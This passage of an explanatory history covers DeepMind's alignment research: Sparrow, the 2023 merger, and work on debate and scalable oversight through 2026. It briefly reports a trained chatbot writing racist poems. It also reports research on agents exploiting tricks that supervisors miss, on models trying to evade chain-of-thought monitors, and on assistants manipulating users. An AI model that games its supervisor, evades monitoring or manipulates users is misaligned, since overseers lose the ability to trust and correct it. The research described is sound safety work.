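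Sparrow is the clearest case of ethics research shaping one of the team's systems. Weidinger, Gabriel and Isaac co-wrote the paper, along with John Mellor, the second author of the 2021 survey of risks. The rules about harm drew on three of the survey's six areas: discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and human-computer interaction. Glaese and colleagues chose harms that they could express as rules and reduce with human feedback. They left out goals such as environmental justice, which no rule for a chatbot could achieve.

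In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled that Sparrow had learned fairly well to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but was willing to write horribly racist poems after the team trained it on some poetry. He was speaking about four years later and gave no figures, but his account shows that the 8% may be a poor guide to Sparrow's behaviour on tasks outside its original training. Irving gave the failure as one reason he trusts generalisation less than many people at AI companies do. His interviewer objected that a more capable model would surely extend the lesson to poems. Irving replied that better models may generalise better, but that current ones still make many mistakes and developers should not rely on generalisation so much.

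Sparrow was not the only safety research that used Chinchilla. In 2023 the Alignment Team carried out an interpretability study of the model.

### Whether the work sped up AI

Research of this kind may also bring dangerous AI closer. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, raised this concern with Irving in 2022, saying that work on overseeing models and getting explanations from them is close to ordinary research on making AI more capable. Irving agreed that the concern was relevant. He said his methods get powerful behaviour out of a small amount of human feedback, which makes AI more useful as well as easier to supervise, and he accepted that they might speed up the arrival of AGI.

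Irving's defence was differential progress, the idea that research can reduce risk overall if its safety gains outweigh its capability gains. As AI grows stronger, people have to keep up with what it is doing and why. He thought this required AI systems that are reasonably honest when they explain themselves, and a way of questioning them that still works when the human judge makes mistakes. He worked mostly on the second problem. He did not think solving only the first could make AI safe, so he felt forced into work that advanced capabilities.

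The objection applies to some of the projects much more than to others. The red teaming study mainly found faults and added little to what Gopher could do. GopherCite and Sparrow each made a model more useful and easier to check through the same training, so the two effects are hard to separate. Gopher was a direct advance in capability, and Irving had a large part in it. His known part in Chinchilla was small, but Chinchilla probably did more to speed up the field than any of the others, because DeepMind kept the model private but published a recipe that other developers could use to get more from their computers.

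His defence works only if the safety research needed models this strong, and the evidence for that is mixed. GopherCite worked best with the largest version of Gopher, but Perez and colleagues found that smaller models could also attack the chatbot effectively. His case would be stronger if Gopher made little difference to the pace of AI development. This is plausible, since OpenAI already had a 175-billion-parameter model and Microsoft and Nvidia were building one with 530 billion.

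The methods must also keep working as AI becomes more capable, and companies must use them to keep control of their systems, not just to release products sooner. The racist poems are a small sign that the first condition may not hold, and the unsolved problem that Barnes found in debate is a more serious one. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the right time to slow AI down had already passed. If so, any acceleration from his earlier work did more harm, and the gain in safety has to be larger to make up for it.

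## From two alignment teams to one after the 2023 merger

On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI group in its research division, to form Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected the combined team to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research. According to The Next Web, his first big project was a series of models that handle text, images and other data, which became Gemini. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, led the merged company until August 2026, when he became chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge (*Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

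Google DeepMind (2023) said that the merger would speed up its work and help it build more capable systems "safely and responsibly", and Pichai used much the same words. Both statements were general and did not assign safety work to a particular team. One commenter on the news asked whether the merger would neuter DeepMind's safety researchers or cut them off from the rest of the company.

### The teams before and after

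A month before the merger, Krakovna and Shah listed three relevant teams. In August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described a single AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), the company's main group for technical work on existential risk.

| | March 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Scalable Alignment, Alignment, Strategy and Governance | ASAT, made up of AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety |
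| Leaders | Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe, one for each team | Anca Dragan, Shah, Dafoe and Dave Orr together, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor |
| Research on human oversight | Mostly SAT | A subteam of AGI Alignment |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Alignment, and Strategy and Governance | Frontier Safety |

Dragan also led the wider AI Safety and Alignment organisation, which contained ASAT and two other groups. One, Gemini Safety, trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. The other, Voices of All in Alignment, worked on alignment techniques for people with differing values and viewpoints.

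The safety teams grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, or about 90% in total. The person who calculated these figures told a reader that the AGI safety staff numbered 30 to 50, depending on where one drew the boundary, excluding people working on present-day safety and on resistance to attacks. If the two alignment teams started with 20 to 25 people, as a colleague estimated in 2022, this growth would have brought them to between 38 and 48. The two counts may not cover the same people, since ASAT also included Frontier Safety. Still, the merger did not shrink this part of the company.

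### When SAT ended

SAT probably ended between February and August 2024, though no available public record gives the date. In February Google DeepMind announced Dragan's organisation, which combined existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) described Dragan as a Berkeley computer science professor who had worked on safety at Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company. Press coverage of the announcement referred to Scalable Alignment as an existing team in London and reported that a new AGI safety team in the United States would work alongside it.

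Six months later, Shah and his co-authors wrote that they had "evolved into" ASAT since their last post, the 2022 job notice for both the Alignment Team and SAT, so ASAT grew out of both. They did not say when or why the teams had combined. The February coverage may have used a name that DeepMind had already dropped, in which case SAT ended before then.

It is also unclear where the researchers who built Sparrow went. Gemini Safety did the most similar work, training chatbots for safety and running automated red teaming, but it may not have employed the same people.

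The ethics researchers stayed outside Dragan's organisation, as they had been outside Technical AGI Safety. Shah and colleagues named the Ethics and Responsibility teams as collaborators and mentioned joint work on the ethics of AI assistants, including how an assistant might manipulate its user. In April 2024 Google moved more of its responsible-AI staff into DeepMind. UKTN (2024) reported that Google wanted a more unified department that could bring safety research into product development.

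DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. There is no sign that ASAT moved with it, and it is unclear how many of the 90 were ethics researchers who had worked with SAT.

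### Irving's departure

Irving left before the two teams combined. In his 2026 post *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. He started there in April 2024.

In 2024, Irving explained his move to AISI. He thought that safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI, and that every existing technical approach still had important problems to solve before anyone could rely on it. He therefore believed that governments and companies needed to coordinate to gain time, and that very few senior researchers were working on this. He had asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He was also relieved to be doing work he was confident was good overall, because living with the argument for differential progress had made him uneasy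 day to day at DeepMind. He told Perrigo, a journalist at TIME, that companies would find it hard to put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they wanted to.

He did not mention the merger in either account. The merger may have added to the commercial pressure he described, but he was writing about AI companies in general and had also worked at OpenAI.

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research for policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to need a large company's models. By 2026 he called that view "a bad take". He now thought that only some research needed that access, and that groupthink and shared habits had led companies to pursue too narrow a set of approaches. That year he left AISI and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research that puts more weight on theory.

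It is just as hard to establish that the merger caused the reorganisation. The merger directly produced the company's new top leadership, but Dragan's organisation came ten months later, and press reports linked it to other factors, such as criticism that Gemini would write election disinformation on request and competition with OpenAI's Superalignment team. An indirect link is plausible, because the merged company concentrated on Gemini and then needed a large team to make it safe. Irving's departure may also have made it easier to put both alignment teams under one leadership. Nobody involved has publicly given either explanation.

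### Debate research after 2022

Research on debate continued through all these changes. The doubly-efficient version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2023 had made the honest player's work feasible, but that work still grew in proportion to the length of an argument that a human could judge. An AI system might recognise a correct answer by a shortcut that it cannot easily put into words, while a full argument that a person can follow step by step might be enormously long, and the honest player would still have to do the work for the long argument. Shah and colleagues wanted a version in which the work depends on the length of the shorter argument that an AI could judge.

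The team also tested debate with language models, using weaker models as judges in place of people. It did not train the models to debate or to judge. The results, which Shah and colleagues summarised in 2024, were mostly disappointing:

- When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, theory suggested that a debate should help the judge about as much as seeing the information. It helped significantly less.
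- When everyone had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one.
- There was only limited evidence that stronger debaters made the judge much more accurate. Shah and colleagues thought debate needed this effect to succeed in the long run.

They blamed the results on the judges, because the debaters' arguments seemed quite good. They planned to train the judges to act more like people, and then train the debaters. If they were right, the results are only weak evidence against debate with human judges. But their explanation was an impression from reading the debates, and they had not yet tested it.

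A reader of the 2024 update raised a more basic objection, using the example of an inventor who shows a manager a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. An engineer knows this is impossible, but the manager does not understand why, and is impressed when the inventor plugs something in and it works. A member of the team replied that the engineer could split the case into smaller claims, such as that scientists have tested the conservation of energy many times. The engineer and the inventor would then debate only a claim the inventor disputes, so the manager would not have to understand the rest.

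The reader doubted that this would help a judge who could not grasp what energy is. The team member did not expect the gap to be that large, given enough time and explanation, and wanted to keep it small by aligning AI systems in stages. So they disagreed partly about how far AI can surpass its judges before debate stops working.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 the team published prover-estimator debate to address the problem that Barnes could not fix, in which an argument contains an error that neither debater can locate. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explained in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the first debater, the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, no longer has to pick out the false claim and instead gives each one a probability of being true. The prover has to say which probability is unreasonable.

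For example, suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, the opponent would have to guess which step was wrong and would be right only one time in a hundred. The new rules let the opponent give every step a 99% chance of being right. The prover cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong, because it cannot find the mistake either.

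Irving stayed involved in this work after he moved to AISI, and in comments on the method he listed some of its conditions. The argument must be stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities do not change its conclusion. The prover must also know how to answer the claims correctly, and the two debaters must have similar abilities, because a much stronger prover can make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

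Shah and Farquhar described the method as progress on the problem, which is compatible with Irving's view in 2026 that there was still no good solution. There is little experimental evidence either way. Irving thought the experiments since Barnes's had been too weak to detect the flaw. He told 80,000 Hours that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, while people can argue for hours.

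### ASAT in 2026

By July 2026, the part of ASAT working on amplified oversight, the company's term for scalable oversight, was spending most of its effort on debate experiments. It had not yet published most of this work.

It had published a study of people checking facts in AI answers, which continued the research behind GopherCite. Evidence found by an AI helped the checkers a lot. Adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy. This matters for SAT's old plan, which assumed explanations would help human supervisors.

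The group also studied a method for cases in which the supervisor would not notice an agent's trick. The method trains the agent on one step at a time, so the agent gains nothing from a trick whose reward comes several steps later. The supervisor scores each step partly on how useful it is likely to be later, so the agent can still learn long plans whose benefits the supervisor can foresee.

Other parts of ASAT had taken up SAT's second aim, matching a model's explanations to its real reasoning. They studied the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning may have little to do with the answer on an easy task, but a model may need the written steps to get a hard one right, so those steps should be useful to a monitor. ASAT's experiments supported this, as models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks that required a chain of thought.

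ASAT had also changed how it worked with the Gemini teams. In 2024 a member of ASAT guessed that doing only practical safety work would slow its research about tenfold, because most such work had little to do with misalignment. Shah and Farquhar wrote in 2026 that the team had historically avoided Gemini's current priorities for similar reasons. By then, in a newer area called Deep Alignment, the team was choosing projects that seemed likely to carry over to future systems and working closely with the Gemini teams to put them into use.

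They thought current models were probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research that alignment methods would transfer. They also wanted to be ready in case Gemini models soon did that research. This brought ASAT closer to SAT's way of working, since SAT had always tested its methods on the strongest models available. But SAT's Sparrow was a research system, while ASAT was now trying to change models that Google releases to the public.
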